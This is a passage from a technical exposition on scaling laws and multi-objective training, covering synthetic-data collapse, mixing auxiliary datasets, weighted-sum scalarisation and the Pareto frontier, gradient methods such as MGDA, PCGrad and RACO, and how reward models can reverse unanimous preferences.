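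Other remedies change the training procedure. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies a predictor that sees each example once and adjusts its coefficients after each one. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic labels leads to the same collapse, but a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that repeatedly mixing in real data can limit the damage, as long as the amount of real data grows at least as fast as the amount of synthetic data.

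Making the model larger does not reliably help. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. They report that results from GPT-2 models trained on short stories and from small image networks support these findings.

Synthetic labels can be biased even when the model that generates them learned from error-free examples. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) considers a model that learns from fewer examples than it has coefficients, then generates labels. If it has 1,000 coefficients and learns from 500 noiseless examples whose inputs vary equally in all directions, it recovers on average only half of the target's squared size. A second model trained on its outputs inherits this gap, no matter how many outputs it trains on.

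### One target, different inputs

Wu and colleagues remove the disagreement between labels by giving all datasets the same target. The datasets differ only in their inputs and the amount of label noise. For example, a company's main data might be questions from programmers, and its auxiliary data might be text from encyclopaedias and novels, with the same rule giving the best output on both.

If dataset i has nᵢ examples, noise of variance σᵢ² and inputs that vary by sᵢⱼ along direction j, it adds

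nᵢsᵢⱼ/σᵢ²

to the information about the target's coefficient in that direction. The contributions from all datasets add up. Fitting the coefficient then costs a test loss of roughly the variance of the test inputs along direction j divided by the total information. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, no method can do better than this if it also leaves out directions that aren't worth fitting. The comparison is by worst case over a class of targets whose coefficients in the minor directions are limited in size.

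Suppose the main inputs have a variance of 1 along one major direction and 0.01 along each of ten minor ones. The auxiliary inputs have a variance of 0.01 along the major direction and 1 along each minor one. All labels have a noise variance of 1, and the company cares only about the loss on the main inputs.

| Training data | Loss from major direction | Loss from minor directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
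| 100 main examples | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 200 main examples | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 100 auxiliary examples | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 100 of each | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The auxiliary data are nearly useless alone, but adding them to the main data cuts the loss to a tenth. Adding another 100 main examples instead would only have halved it. The auxiliary data help because they provide information about the minor directions, and the main data contain very little of it.

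### When mixing improves the exponent

Wu and colleagues let the variances follow power laws to find out whether this also changes the rate of improvement. The main inputs have variance j^−a1 along direction j and the auxiliary inputs have variance j^−a2, with both exponents above 1. (These exponents are written α1 and α2 in the paper, but are unrelated to the mixing fraction.) The spectral gap h = a1 − a2 is positive if the auxiliary inputs vary relatively more along the minor directions. There are n main examples and n^r auxiliary ones, so r controls how fast the auxiliary dataset grows. As in the central model, leaving out all directions beyond k results in a loss of about k^−ν.

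Up to constants, the best achievable loss is the minimum over k of

k^−ν + Σⱼ 1/(n + n^r j^h)

where the sum runs over the first k directions. With the main data alone, each fitted direction costs 1/n, and the loss falls as n^(−ν/(ν+1)), the usual rate for noisy labels.

The auxiliary data become the better source of information beyond direction n^((1−r)/h), where n^r j^h exceeds n. Theorem 3 shows that the mixture has a better exponent than either dataset alone if and only if

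h > 1 and 1 − h/(1 + ν) < r < 1

The loss then falls with an exponent of (h − 1 + r)/h.

For example, Wu and colleagues run a simulation with a1 = 3.2, a2 = 1.2 and a target with ν = 3.4. The gap is then h = 2, and the lower limit for r is 0.55.

| Growth of auxiliary data, r | Main data only | Auxiliary data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
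| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At r = 0.8, a company with a million main examples has about 63,000 auxiliary ones. Ignoring constants, the regression can fit 23 directions with the main data alone, for a loss of about 0.000023. With both datasets, it can fit about 39 directions, for a loss of about 0.000004. The main data provide most of the information for only the first 4 of these, and the auxiliary data provide most of it for the rest.

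At r = 0.4, the auxiliary data become the better source only from direction 63 onwards. To reach that direction, the regression would have to fit so many directions from the main data that the error from noise would outweigh any gain. At r = 1 or more, the auxiliary data alone achieve the best rate, and the main data can improve only the constant factor. With equal numbers of examples, the auxiliary data are therefore more useful for the main task than the main data, because they contain much more information about the minor directions.

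The condition h > 1 ensures that the directions covered by the auxiliary data add little loss in total. The loss from direction j falls as j^−h, so if h is above 1, the total is about as large as the loss from the first few directions. If h is 1 or less, most of the total comes from the directions fitted last, and the mixture does no better than the better of the two datasets. If h = 0, the inputs have the same variances in both datasets, and the second dataset is more of the same data.

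Ordinary ridge regression on the pooled data achieves the improved exponent, up to logarithmic factors, if the developer chooses the ridge penalty well. It doesn't require knowing the covariance of either dataset or which dataset each example came from. The proof assumes that both sets of inputs have the same principal directions. In simulations with real image features and artificial labels, the formula for the regression's loss remained accurate without that assumption.

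A stricter limit is that ν must exceed h, because otherwise the target's output on the auxiliary inputs would be infinite. The mixture therefore improves the exponent only when ν is above 1, where the loss on the main data alone already falls with an exponent above a half. The estimate for language models is only 0.34, so the theorem, taken literally, rules out a better exponent for them. Auxiliary data could still lower their loss by a constant factor.

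### The language-model experiment

Wu and colleagues nevertheless looked for the effect in a language model with 81.5 million parameters, similar in design to GPT-2 and very small by current standards. The main data were n tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with n between about 4 million and 20 million. The auxiliary data came from six other kinds of text. Code from GitHub made up 64 per cent, and the rest was web pages, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia articles. The two datasets were the same size at the smallest n, and the auxiliary dataset grew as n^r. They tested all the models on StackExchange text.

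The loss fell faster with the mixture than with either dataset alone at r = 1.25, where the auxiliary data reach about 30 million tokens when the main data reach 20 million. Wu and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement at r = 0.75 or r = 1.75. They also found that tokens that are rare on StackExchange were relatively more common in the auxiliary text. They compare this to the larger variance along minor directions in the regression.

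In both the theorem and the experiment, mixing helps only in a limited range of r. In the theorem, that range is below 1, but in the experiment mixing helped at r = 1.25.

The runs were also short and of unequal length. A model trained on the smallest main dataset received about 130 updates, and one trained on the mixture received twice as many because the mixture contained twice as many tokens. A control experiment, in which the auxiliary data were 90 per cent StackExchange text, helps to judge how much this matters. The two datasets were nearly the same, so mixing should not have changed the rate. The next table gives the slopes that the paper appears to report for this control. A slope of −0.83 means that the loss falls by 0.58 each time n doubles.

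| Growth of auxiliary data, r | Main data only | Auxiliary data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.83 | −0.61 | −0.87 |
| 1 | −0.83 | −0.84 | −1.03 |
| 1.25 | −0.83 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| 1.5 | −0.83 | −1.40 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −0.83 | −1.73 | −1.44 |

At r = 1, the mixture is little more than a dataset of twice the size, yet its slope is over 20 per cent steeper than the others. This is probably because the loss falls faster after the first few hundred updates, so any longer run appears to have a better exponent. At r = 1.25, however, the control gains less than 1 per cent over the auxiliary data alone. The improvement with the more varied text at that r is therefore the experiment's best evidence that complementary inputs matter, but it comes from one small model and a fivefold range of data.

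### Disagreement and complementarity together

Contradictory labels slow learning along the minor directions, while complementary inputs can speed it up there. Real auxiliary data will often do both. In the example with one major and ten minor directions, suppose that the auxiliary target differs from the main one by b in each minor coefficient. The auxiliary data provide 100 of the 101 units of information there, so the pooled fit takes on almost all of that difference. This adds about 0.098b² to the loss, which would otherwise be 0.011. At b = 0.5, the total is 0.035, still much better than the 0.11 from the main data alone. At b = 1, it is 0.109, and the benefit is almost gone. The same difference of 1 in the major coefficient would add only 0.0001, because the main data outweigh the auxiliary data there by 100 to 1. Before using a borrowed dataset, a developer should therefore check its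 labels most carefully on the kinds of input that are rare in the main data.

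## Can a weighted sum of losses reach every good compromise?

In the central model, minimising a weighted sum of the two losses can reach every point on the Pareto frontier, as can choosing a mixing fraction or a safety cap. This depends on the shape of the squared losses. In other models, the frontier can contain compromises that no weighted sum can reach.

### Why convexity is enough

Each predictor is a point on a graph with its performance loss on one axis and its safety loss on the other. Points with the same weighted total w1L1 + w2L2 lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards the origin until its last contact with the set of achievable points. If the frontier bulges towards the origin, every point on it is the last contact for some slope. If the frontier has a dent, the line passes the points inside the dent before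 making its last contact elsewhere, so no choice of weights selects them.

A weighted sum can reach the whole frontier if the achievable loss pairs and all pairs worse than an achievable one together form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The two-target regression meets this condition because averaging the coefficients of two predictors gives losses no higher than the average of their losses. For example, predictors A and C from the first table have losses of (0, 8) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 5). Averaging their coefficients gives predictor B, which has losses of (0.5, 4.5).

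Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) state the general result in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* If every loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, each point on the frontier can be reached by minimising a weighted sum of the losses with some set of non-negative weights. Without convexity, a weighted sum can miss some good compromises. A model that minimises a sum with positive weights is still always on the frontier, but training must find that minimum for this to apply.

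### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose that a developer can choose among only three models:

| Model | Performance loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of P, S and M is better than another on both losses, so all three are on the frontier. With a weight of w on performance and 1 − w on safety, the totals are 1 − w for P, w for S and 0.6 for M. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so either P or S always has a lower total than M. The lowest total belongs to S when w is below 0.5 and to P when w is above 0.5.

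Capping the safety loss at 0.6 does select M, because the cap rules out P, and M has a lower performance loss than S. The Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum, can also select M. With weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted loss is 0.3 for M and 0.5 for P and S. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) presents this method and the weighted sum as the two popular ways to express a trade-off, and gives convexity as the condition under which the weighted sum recovers all good compromises.

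But M is a good compromise only if the developer has to use the same model for every query. Tossing a fair coin for each query and answering with P on heads and S on tails gives an average loss of 0.5 on both objectives, which beats M. Changing the coin's odds can reach any point on the straight line between P and S, which fills in the dent.

Whether a developer should accept the coin toss depends on what the losses don't measure. If one full answer to a dangerous request is enough to cause the damage, someone who asks twice will probably get a full answer from the coin toss, whereas M gives the same cautious answer each time. A loss that averages over single queries doesn't capture this difference.

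### A network that is too small for its tasks

In the three-model example, the dent was there by assumption. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show how one arises in a simple network. The network learns k regression tasks from the same inputs. A shared layer first compresses each input into q numbers, and each task then has its own set of coefficients, called a head, that turns these q numbers into a prediction. Everything is linear, and q is the width of the network. (These letters are unrelated to the k and q of the limited-data formulas.)

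If q is at least k, the shared layer can compute the best linear prediction for every task and pass each one to its own head. All tasks can then reach their lowest possible loss at once, so the frontier is a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum reaches it for any positive weights. If q is smaller than k, the shared layer has too few outputs to carry a separate prediction for each task, so lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

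The competition is easiest to describe at width 1. Let ŷᵢ be the list of best linear predictions for task i on the training examples, and let s be the list of values that the shared layer computes for the same examples, scaled to length 1. Each head can only multiply s by a constant. The best constant leaves an excess loss of

‖ŷᵢ‖² − ⟨ŷᵢ, s⟩²

for task i, so the network has to find an s for which all the squares ⟨ŷᵢ, s⟩² are large.

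As s varies, the products ⟨ŷᵢ, s⟩ trace the surface of an ellipsoid, which is convex. But the loss depends only on their squares, because a head can correct a wrong sign. Ignoring the signs folds the ellipsoid onto itself and turns one surface into 2^(k−1) surfaces for k tasks (four for three tasks). These surfaces can form a valley where they cross, and a weighted sum cannot reach a frontier point at the bottom of a valley.

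A weighted sum of losses can miss a good compromise. Suppose three tasks have target lists ŷᵢ of unit length, with a cosine of −0.2 between each pair, so that the tasks are slightly opposed. Among networks of width 1 with equal losses on all three tasks, the best has an excess loss of 0.64 on each. Three other networks each specialise in one task, with a loss of 0.2 on it and 0.8 on the other two. Averaged over these specialists, the loss on every task is 0.6. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one specialist therefore has a weighted sum of 0.6 or less, compared with 0.64 for the balanced network, so minimising the weighted sum never produces the balanced network, even though it is on the frontier.

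Hu and colleagues illustrate the valley with a similar example in which the cosines are about −0.44. At those values the balanced point is not on the frontier, because it leaves an excess loss of 0.78 on each task, while another network of the same width has lower losses of 0.04, 0.76 and 0.76. The illustration works for cosines between 0 and −1/3, and the theorem behind it doesn't depend on the example.

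More capacity removes the problem. For the three tasks with cosines of −0.2, the formulas give:

| Width q | Lowest equal loss on all three tasks | Do any weights select it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | no |
| 2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes |

Hu and colleagues prove that a non-linear two-layer network with one hidden unit per task and training example can fit the training data for every task perfectly, but such a network may still predict badly on new inputs.

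This fix also depends on the separate heads. In the central model, a single output has to fit both targets, so a wider network would face the same conflict. Hu and colleagues' network is a better model of a system that scores an answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness than of an assistant that has to return one reply.

Their remedy for small networks is to choose at random, for each input, which of two trained networks answers. The expected loss on each task is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses. This makes the set of achievable losses convex, so each point on the new frontier minimises some weighted sum. But the weights alone don't determine how often to use each network. In the three-model example with equal weights, P, S and every random mix of the two have the same weighted sum of 0.5, so the developer still has to choose the odds, for instance with a cap.

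With squared loss, averaging the outputs of two networks gives a loss no higher than choosing between them at random. But representing the average of two networks of width 1 generally requires a network of width 2. The dent in the frontier therefore comes from the model's limited size and would disappear if the model could hold both solutions at once.

### Two tasks are a special case

Hu and colleagues show that, at width 1, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if and only if the signs of some targets can be reversed so that no pair of targets has a negative inner product ⟨ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ⟩. Reversing a target's sign doesn't change the problem, because its head can reverse the sign back.

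Three mutually opposed targets fail this test. Reversing one of them changes the sign of two of the three products, so the number of negative products stays odd and can't reach zero. Two targets always pass because they have only one product, and if it is negative, reversing either target makes it positive. In the paper's terms, some choice of signs always makes the 2 × 2 Gram matrix (the table of products between the targets) non-negative. Lemma 3.4 then puts the whole frontier on one surface, and Theorem 3.10 guarantees that weighted sums reach all of it. Width 1 is also the only width that is too small for two tasks, so in this model the failure can't occur with performance and safety alone.

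A direct calculation confirms this. Suppose that both targets have length 1 and are at an angle of θ to each other, and that s is at an angle of φ to the first. The two squares are

cos²φ = (1 + cos 2φ)/2

cos²(φ − θ) = (1 + cos(2φ − 2θ))/2

As φ changes, this pair of values moves around an ellipse. The frontier is an arc of the ellipse that bulges towards lower losses, so each point on it has a tangent line that corresponds to some choice of weights. For example, when the cosine between the two targets is −0.2, equal weights give a network with a loss of 0.4 on both tasks.

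Each further objective makes the condition harder to meet. If a fair coin decided the sign of each product, the condition would hold with a probability of 1/2 for three tasks, 1/64 for five and about 1 in 70 billion for ten. Hu and colleagues find that the probability falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks when the targets are random. With three objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, a weighted sum could therefore miss some good compromises. This could also happen with two objectives if the models aren't linear, as the three-model example shows.

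### Methods that follow both gradients

Some researchers have tried to avoid weights by looking at the gradients during training. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step normally goes the opposite way. With a weighted sum of losses, the step goes against the weighted sum of their gradients, which may lower one loss while raising the other.

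Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describe several alternatives. The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) looks for a step that lowers all losses. With two gradients g1 and g2, it finds the fraction a between 0 and 1 for which

ag1 + (1 − a)g2

is shortest, and steps in the opposite direction. It stops when this combination is zero, because no small step can then improve both losses. PCGrad checks whether the gradients conflict, meaning that their product ⟨g1, g2⟩ is negative. If they do, it replaces g1 with

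g1 − (⟨g1, g2⟩/‖g2‖²) g2

which removes the part of g1 that works against g2. It treats g2 in the same way and then follows the sum.

On the two-target regression, the gradients are

g1 = 2Σ(β − β1)

g2 = 2Σ(β − β2)

The gradients g1 and g2 point in opposite directions if and only if β lies on the line segment between the two targets. For the compromise β = αβ1 + (1 − α)β2, the combination αg1 + (1 − α)g2 is zero, so MGDA stops. PCGrad stops too, because removing the conflicting part of each gradient leaves nothing. The segment consists of all the good compromises, so both methods stop at the first one they reach, and the starting point determines which one that is.

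The next table shows this for predictor D, which has coefficients (1, 0), a performance loss of 1 and a safety loss of 5. The first step multiplies the gradient by 0.1, and the last column assumes very small steps. Each cell lists the performance loss, then the safety loss.

| Method | After the first step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.16 and 3.56 | 2 and 2 |
| MGDA | 0.82 and 4.82 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
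| PCGrad | 0.94 and 3.66 | 0.76 and 3.8 |

The equal-weight sum immediately raises the performance loss, while the other two methods lower both losses. All three end on the frontier. In this example, MGDA goes straight to predictor B, the nearest point of the segment. Starting from coefficients of (0, 0), it would have gone to C. Starting from A, which is perfect for performance and has a safety loss of 8, it wouldn't move, because any improvement in safety would worsen performance. That makes it a poor method for adding safety to a finished model. A developer who wants a particular trade-off still has to specify it.

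### Do the special methods do better in practice?

Kurin and colleagues compared MGDA, PCGrad and other special optimisers with the simplest weighted sum, in which every loss has a weight of 1. They tested them on reinforcement learning and on image tasks, including one with 40 labels per photograph of a face. No special optimiser consistently did better than the plain sum once the plain sum had the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping the training early. They suggest that the special optimisers looked better in earlier papers partly because these optimisers themselves reduce overfitting. Most of the special optimisers also compute a separate gradient for each task, which takes more time and memory.

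Xin and colleagues also varied the weights. They trained translation models from English into two languages at once and set the weights through each language's share of the training batches, which is the mixing fraction. For French and Chinese, they varied the French share from 10 to 90 per cent and drew the frontier through the results. Every special optimiser they tried landed on this frontier rather than beyond it. The optimisers also barely changed their task weights during most of the training runs, so in effect their weights were fixed.

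Which optimiser looked best depended on how much each language counted in the score. MGDA beat PCGrad when French made up 90 per cent of the score, but PCGrad beat MGDA when the languages counted equally. The regression above shows the same effect because MGDA and PCGrad stop at different points on the same frontier. If a benchmark reports only a single average, readers can therefore mistake a different compromise for a better method. The range of learning rates tried can also determine the ranking. In one test, a coarse search over learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed.

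Xin and colleagues also found that, for their translation models, a larger network was a better use of the same computing time than a more elaborate optimiser. Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model with four times as many layers, trained on an ordinary weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and had lower losses on both languages along the whole frontier.

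The results for French and Romanian show that training and test losses can behave differently. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. The training losses showed a clear trade-off, but on test data a single mix of roughly 30 and 70 per cent was best for both languages. The special optimisers stayed close to equal weights and did considerably worse on the test data. As in the central model with limited data, the mix affected overfitting as well as the compromise between the languages.

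Hu and colleagues tested their theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm from its position, velocity and acceleration. They chose three of the seven outputs, for which their condition fails, and trained a linear network of width 1 with 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the frontier and partly along its edges, where the network does well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. MGDA and a faster variant found balanced solutions in the middle.

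These findings are compatible because the network for the robot arm had a single shared number for three tasks, while the translation models had at least 120 million parameters. Most of the translation tests also involved only two tasks, for which even the linear theory predicts no failure. But the theory that Xin and colleagues cite applies only to convex losses, which their networks don't have, so it can't explain why weighted sums worked so well. Hu and colleagues point this out and call for a theory that can explain it.

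More recent work has mostly kept both conclusions. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of the frontier, but reports that they do as well as other methods in many large experiments. It identifies the main difficulty as finding good weights without many training runs. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that equal weights can give unsatisfactory results on some tasks, so they are not a safe default.

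*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence for special methods, in language models. It proposes RACO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At each step, RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction towards a direction that improves both objectives. It limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the developer chose, because without this limit the method tended to drift towards the less important objective.

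They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both good and short. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives conflicted. Across five sets of weights and two model families, RACO had a better frontier than a plain weighted loss and than AMoPO, another method that trains on weighted preference losses. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of one model's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise. RACO also gave a better overall balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a set of safety-relevant prompts. GPT-5.1, used as a judge that puts harmlessness first, preferred RACO's answers in most comparisons, though in one setting RACO won only 43 per cent of them.

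RACO's advantage probably doesn't come from reaching compromises in a dent of the frontier. Under the convergence theorem of Chen, Li and colleagues, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero wherever RACO settles. In the two-target regression, each weighted loss has only one such point, so RACO and a plain weighted sum would end with the same predictor. In a language model, the weighted loss has many such points and training stops early, so a different path can lead to a better model. The comparison may also favour RACO somewhat, because the team tuned the strength of the correction for different groups of models. It is unclear whether equally careful tuning would improve the plain weighted loss as much, but Xin and colleagues found that tuning often accounts for such gains.

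### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model that minimises a weighted sum of losses can be on the frontier and still make a mistake that neither objective requires. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study a reward model that learns from comparisons between responses. Each principle, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, acts as a voter that picks the better response in every pair, and training pools the votes. A 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues showed that the reward model can fail to give response A a higher score than response B even when every principle picks A. Hollender and Kraiczy examine why this happens.

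In the example, a response is a point with two coordinates (x, y). Let its helpfulness be x + y and its toxicity be x. The reward is linear,

r(x, y) = θ1x + θ2y

and the loss for each vote is log(1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The training data contain three responses: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Helpfulness ranks them a, b, c, and low toxicity ranks them c, b, a, so the principles disagree on every pair.

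Suppose helpfulness has four votes for each vote of low toxicity. The reward then follows the order a, b, c, but the opposing votes keep the gaps from growing without limit. The loss depends on the gap between a and b in the same way as on the gap between b and c, so the two are equal at the minimum. The first gap is θ1 and the second is θ1 + θ2, so θ2 is zero. Minimising the loss gives θ1 ≈ 0.97. The reward is therefore proportional to toxicity, because the more helpful responses in these data are also more toxic.

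Now give each response a near-copy and add all the new comparisons to the data. Nearly identical responses produce nearly the same votes, so the best reward hardly changes. Let the copy of c be at (−0.01, 0.02):

| Response | Helpfulness | Toxicity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy of c | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The copy is more helpful and less toxic than c, but it gets a lower reward. The training data include this comparison, with the copy preferred on both principles. However, the two responses are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

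This is consistent with the rule that a weighted sum always ends on the frontier. No other linear reward has a lower loss on both principles' votes, but those losses don't measure how helpful or toxic a response is. A linear reward matches every unanimous preference only if it is a sum of the principles' scores with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive. The reward in the example isn't such a sum, because it rises with toxicity when helpfulness stays the same.

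Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the coefficients. Disputed comparisons create this limit by penalising large gaps, much as a ridge penalty would. Within it, the fit favours the comparisons that lower the loss most, which are the common kinds and those between responses that lie far apart. They show that an explicit limit on coefficient size can produce the same mistake with only one voter.

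They first consider fixing this with a more flexible reward. If the model could give every response its own score, it would rank unanimous pairs correctly. But for polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a set of responses on which the best reward reverses a unanimous preference. They do the same for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters are suitably bounded. The theorems show that no fixed degree or width prevents such reversals on every dataset, but they don't imply that a large reward model fails on a given dataset, because the number of responses in the constructions grows with the degree or width.

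The other fix is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those that don't occur in the training data, if the differences between the compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in all directions. The proof also assumes that at least two principles point in different directions.

A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example, this would give the comparison between c and its copy as much influence as any other single comparison. Equal lengths alone are not enough, though. If the data contain only a, b and c, the best coefficients after rescaling are about (1.36, 0.54), and the reward still places a new response at (−0.01, 0.02) below c. This happens because the three comparisons point in similar directions and contain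 too little information about other directions. Evenly spread directions alone are not enough either, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a case in which the lengths vary by direction.

Covering all directions evenly is much harder than rescaling, because it may require new comparisons, and a language model represents responses with far more than two coordinates. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need. It may be simpler to fit a separate score for each principle and add the scores with positive weights. If each score is accurate, the sum always respects unanimous preferences.

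## Is it better to mix the labels or to learn each objective separately?

A pooled fit learns both objectives at once from labels that contradict each other. A developer could instead fit one regression to the performance labels and another to the safety labels, and then combine them. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't consider this alternative, but the comparison below follows from applying their scaling laws to each fit.

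### Two fits instead of one

Let β̂1 be the regression fitted to the performance labels and β̂2 the one fitted to the safety labels. Their average with weight w is

β = wβ̂1 + (1 − w)β̂2

With unlimited data, β̂1 = β1 and β̂2 = β2, so the average is wβ1 + (1 − w)β2. This is the same as the pooled fit when the mixing fraction α equals w, so both methods reach the same frontier.

With limited data, the two methods give different results, because when the labels are mixed, the random choice of target for each example acts like noise. Fitting each objective separately avoids this noise, because the labels within each set never contradict each other and the developer sets the exact weight on each objective. But each regression has to learn its target from its own labels alone.

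(A developer who can get both labels for every input needs only one fit. The coefficients of a ridge regression depend linearly on the labels, so fitting the averaged labels gives the same result as averaging two fits to the same inputs with the same penalty.)

The earlier example with 1,000 coefficients and 2,000 training examples shows how large the difference can be. At α = 0.75, the 1,500 performance labels determine β1 exactly, but the 500 safety labels recover only half of the squared size of β2. The performance loss is 6(1 − w)² and the safety loss is 6w² + 2.

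| Method | Performance loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no penalty | 2 | 6 |
| Pooled, penalty of 0.15 | 1.55 | 4.75 |
| Separate, 1,500 and 500 labels, w = 0.75 | 0.38 | 5.38 |
| Separate, 1,500 and 500 labels, w = 0.6 | 0.96 | 4.16 |
| Separate, 1,000 labels each, w = 0.75 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The separate fits with w = 0.6 have lower losses than the pooled fit on both objectives, even though a penalty of 0.15 is close to the best for pooled performance. The last row matches the result for unlimited data. This is possible because the weight no longer has to equal the share of labels. The developer can split the labels evenly, learn both targets exactly and choose the compromise afterwards.

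### How much there is to gain

The example favours separate fits because a regression on noiseless labels has no error once it has as many examples as coefficients. But under the central model's power laws, the error of a single-target fit falls only as N^−ν.

The performance fit has αN labels, so its error is of order N^−ν if α is at least a half. The safety fit has only (1 − α)N labels and a larger error, but it enters the average with a weight of 1 − α, which the loss squares. For ν up to 2, its contribution is therefore no larger than N^−ν. With w = α, the performance loss of the average is at most a constant times

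N^−ν + (1 − α)²(1 − ρ)

The error consists of the finite-data error and the mixture error. It doesn't include the overfitting error of the pooled fit, so no ridge penalty is needed and the exponent stays at ν until the mixture error dominates.

The advantage is largest where the two remaining errors are equal. With all constants set to 1, the loss of the separate fits is then twice the mixture error. By Corollary 8, the pooled loss at the best penalty is (1 − α)^(−ν/(ν+1)) times the mixture error. The table uses ρ = 0.5, but the ratio doesn't depend on ρ.

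| ν | 1 − α | Examples, N | Pooled loss | Separate loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.1 | 5.9 million | 0.0090 | 0.010 | 0.9 |
| 0.34 | 0.01 | 4.5 trillion | 0.00016 | 0.0001 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 5 |

With the exponent for language models and a tenth of the labels for safety, fitting each objective separately gives no real gain. With ν = 1 and a hundredth of the labels for safety, the gain is about fivefold. Corollary 8 includes only the largest of the three pooled errors, and including all three would raise the gains to about twofold and tenfold. The constants are unknown, so a factor of 2 in either direction means little. The more reliable result is that separate fits help more when the loss falls quickly and there are few safety labels.

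To fit the targets separately, the developer has to know which target produced each label. A company that has one team label for helpfulness and another for safety knows this, but a company that trains on text from the web usually doesn't. The developer also has to fit two models. The average of two linear rules is a single linear rule of the same size, but averaging the outputs of two neural networks requires running both.

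Careless labelling adds a further cost if the weight and the share of labels differ. With random errors in the labels, the noise in the average is

w²/α + (1 − w)²/(1 − α)

times the noise of a regression on all N labels. This equals 1 at w = α. With α = 0.9 and w = 0.5, it is 2.8, because half of the answer then rests on a tenth of the labels.

### When the two kinds of input differ

Averaging coefficients works in the central model because both losses use the same inputs. Suppose instead that each input has two components with variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5 in the performance inputs and −0.5 in the safety inputs. Let the targets be β1 = (1, 0) and β2 = (−1, 0). Their equally weighted average is (0, 0), which has a loss of 1 on both objectives. With unlimited data, the pooled fit is (0, 0.5), which has a loss of 0.75 on both.

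The pooled fit uses only the second number, which neither target uses. Among performance inputs, the right output rises with the first number, and the second number tends to rise too. Among safety inputs, the right output falls as the first number rises, and the second number tends to fall too. A higher second number therefore weakly predicts a higher right output in both groups, while the first number's relationship to the right output reverses between them.

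Separate fits can find this compromise if the developer replaces the averaging with a second optimisation, choosing the β that minimises

w(β − β̂1)ᵀΣ1(β − β̂1) + (1 − w)(β − β̂2)ᵀΣ2(β − β̂2)

*Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) proposes this two-stage method for targets that depend on only a few of d inputs. The usual way to learn such a target is the lasso, a regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most coefficients to zero. Adding that penalty to a pooled fit can fail because the best compromise may use inputs that neither target uses, as in the example.

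Each method's error is the squared distance between its estimated coefficients and those of the best compromise. With n noisy labels for each target, a single fit has a worst-case error of at least order d/n, whatever penalty it uses. Two lassos followed by the second optimisation achieve an error of order log(d)/n. For d = 1,000, the first rate is about 145 times the second.

The constants could cancel this advantage. The upper bound for the two-stage method contains γ⁷, where γ limits how far the variances of the inputs may be from 1. At γ = 2 that is a factor of 128, so at d = 1,000 the two bounds don't prove that the two-stage method is better, though the upper bound is probably loose. The comparison is also for the worst case over all allowed pairs of input distributions. If all directions have the same variance in both distributions, the compromise is as simple as the targets and a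 single lasso-type fit can do well.

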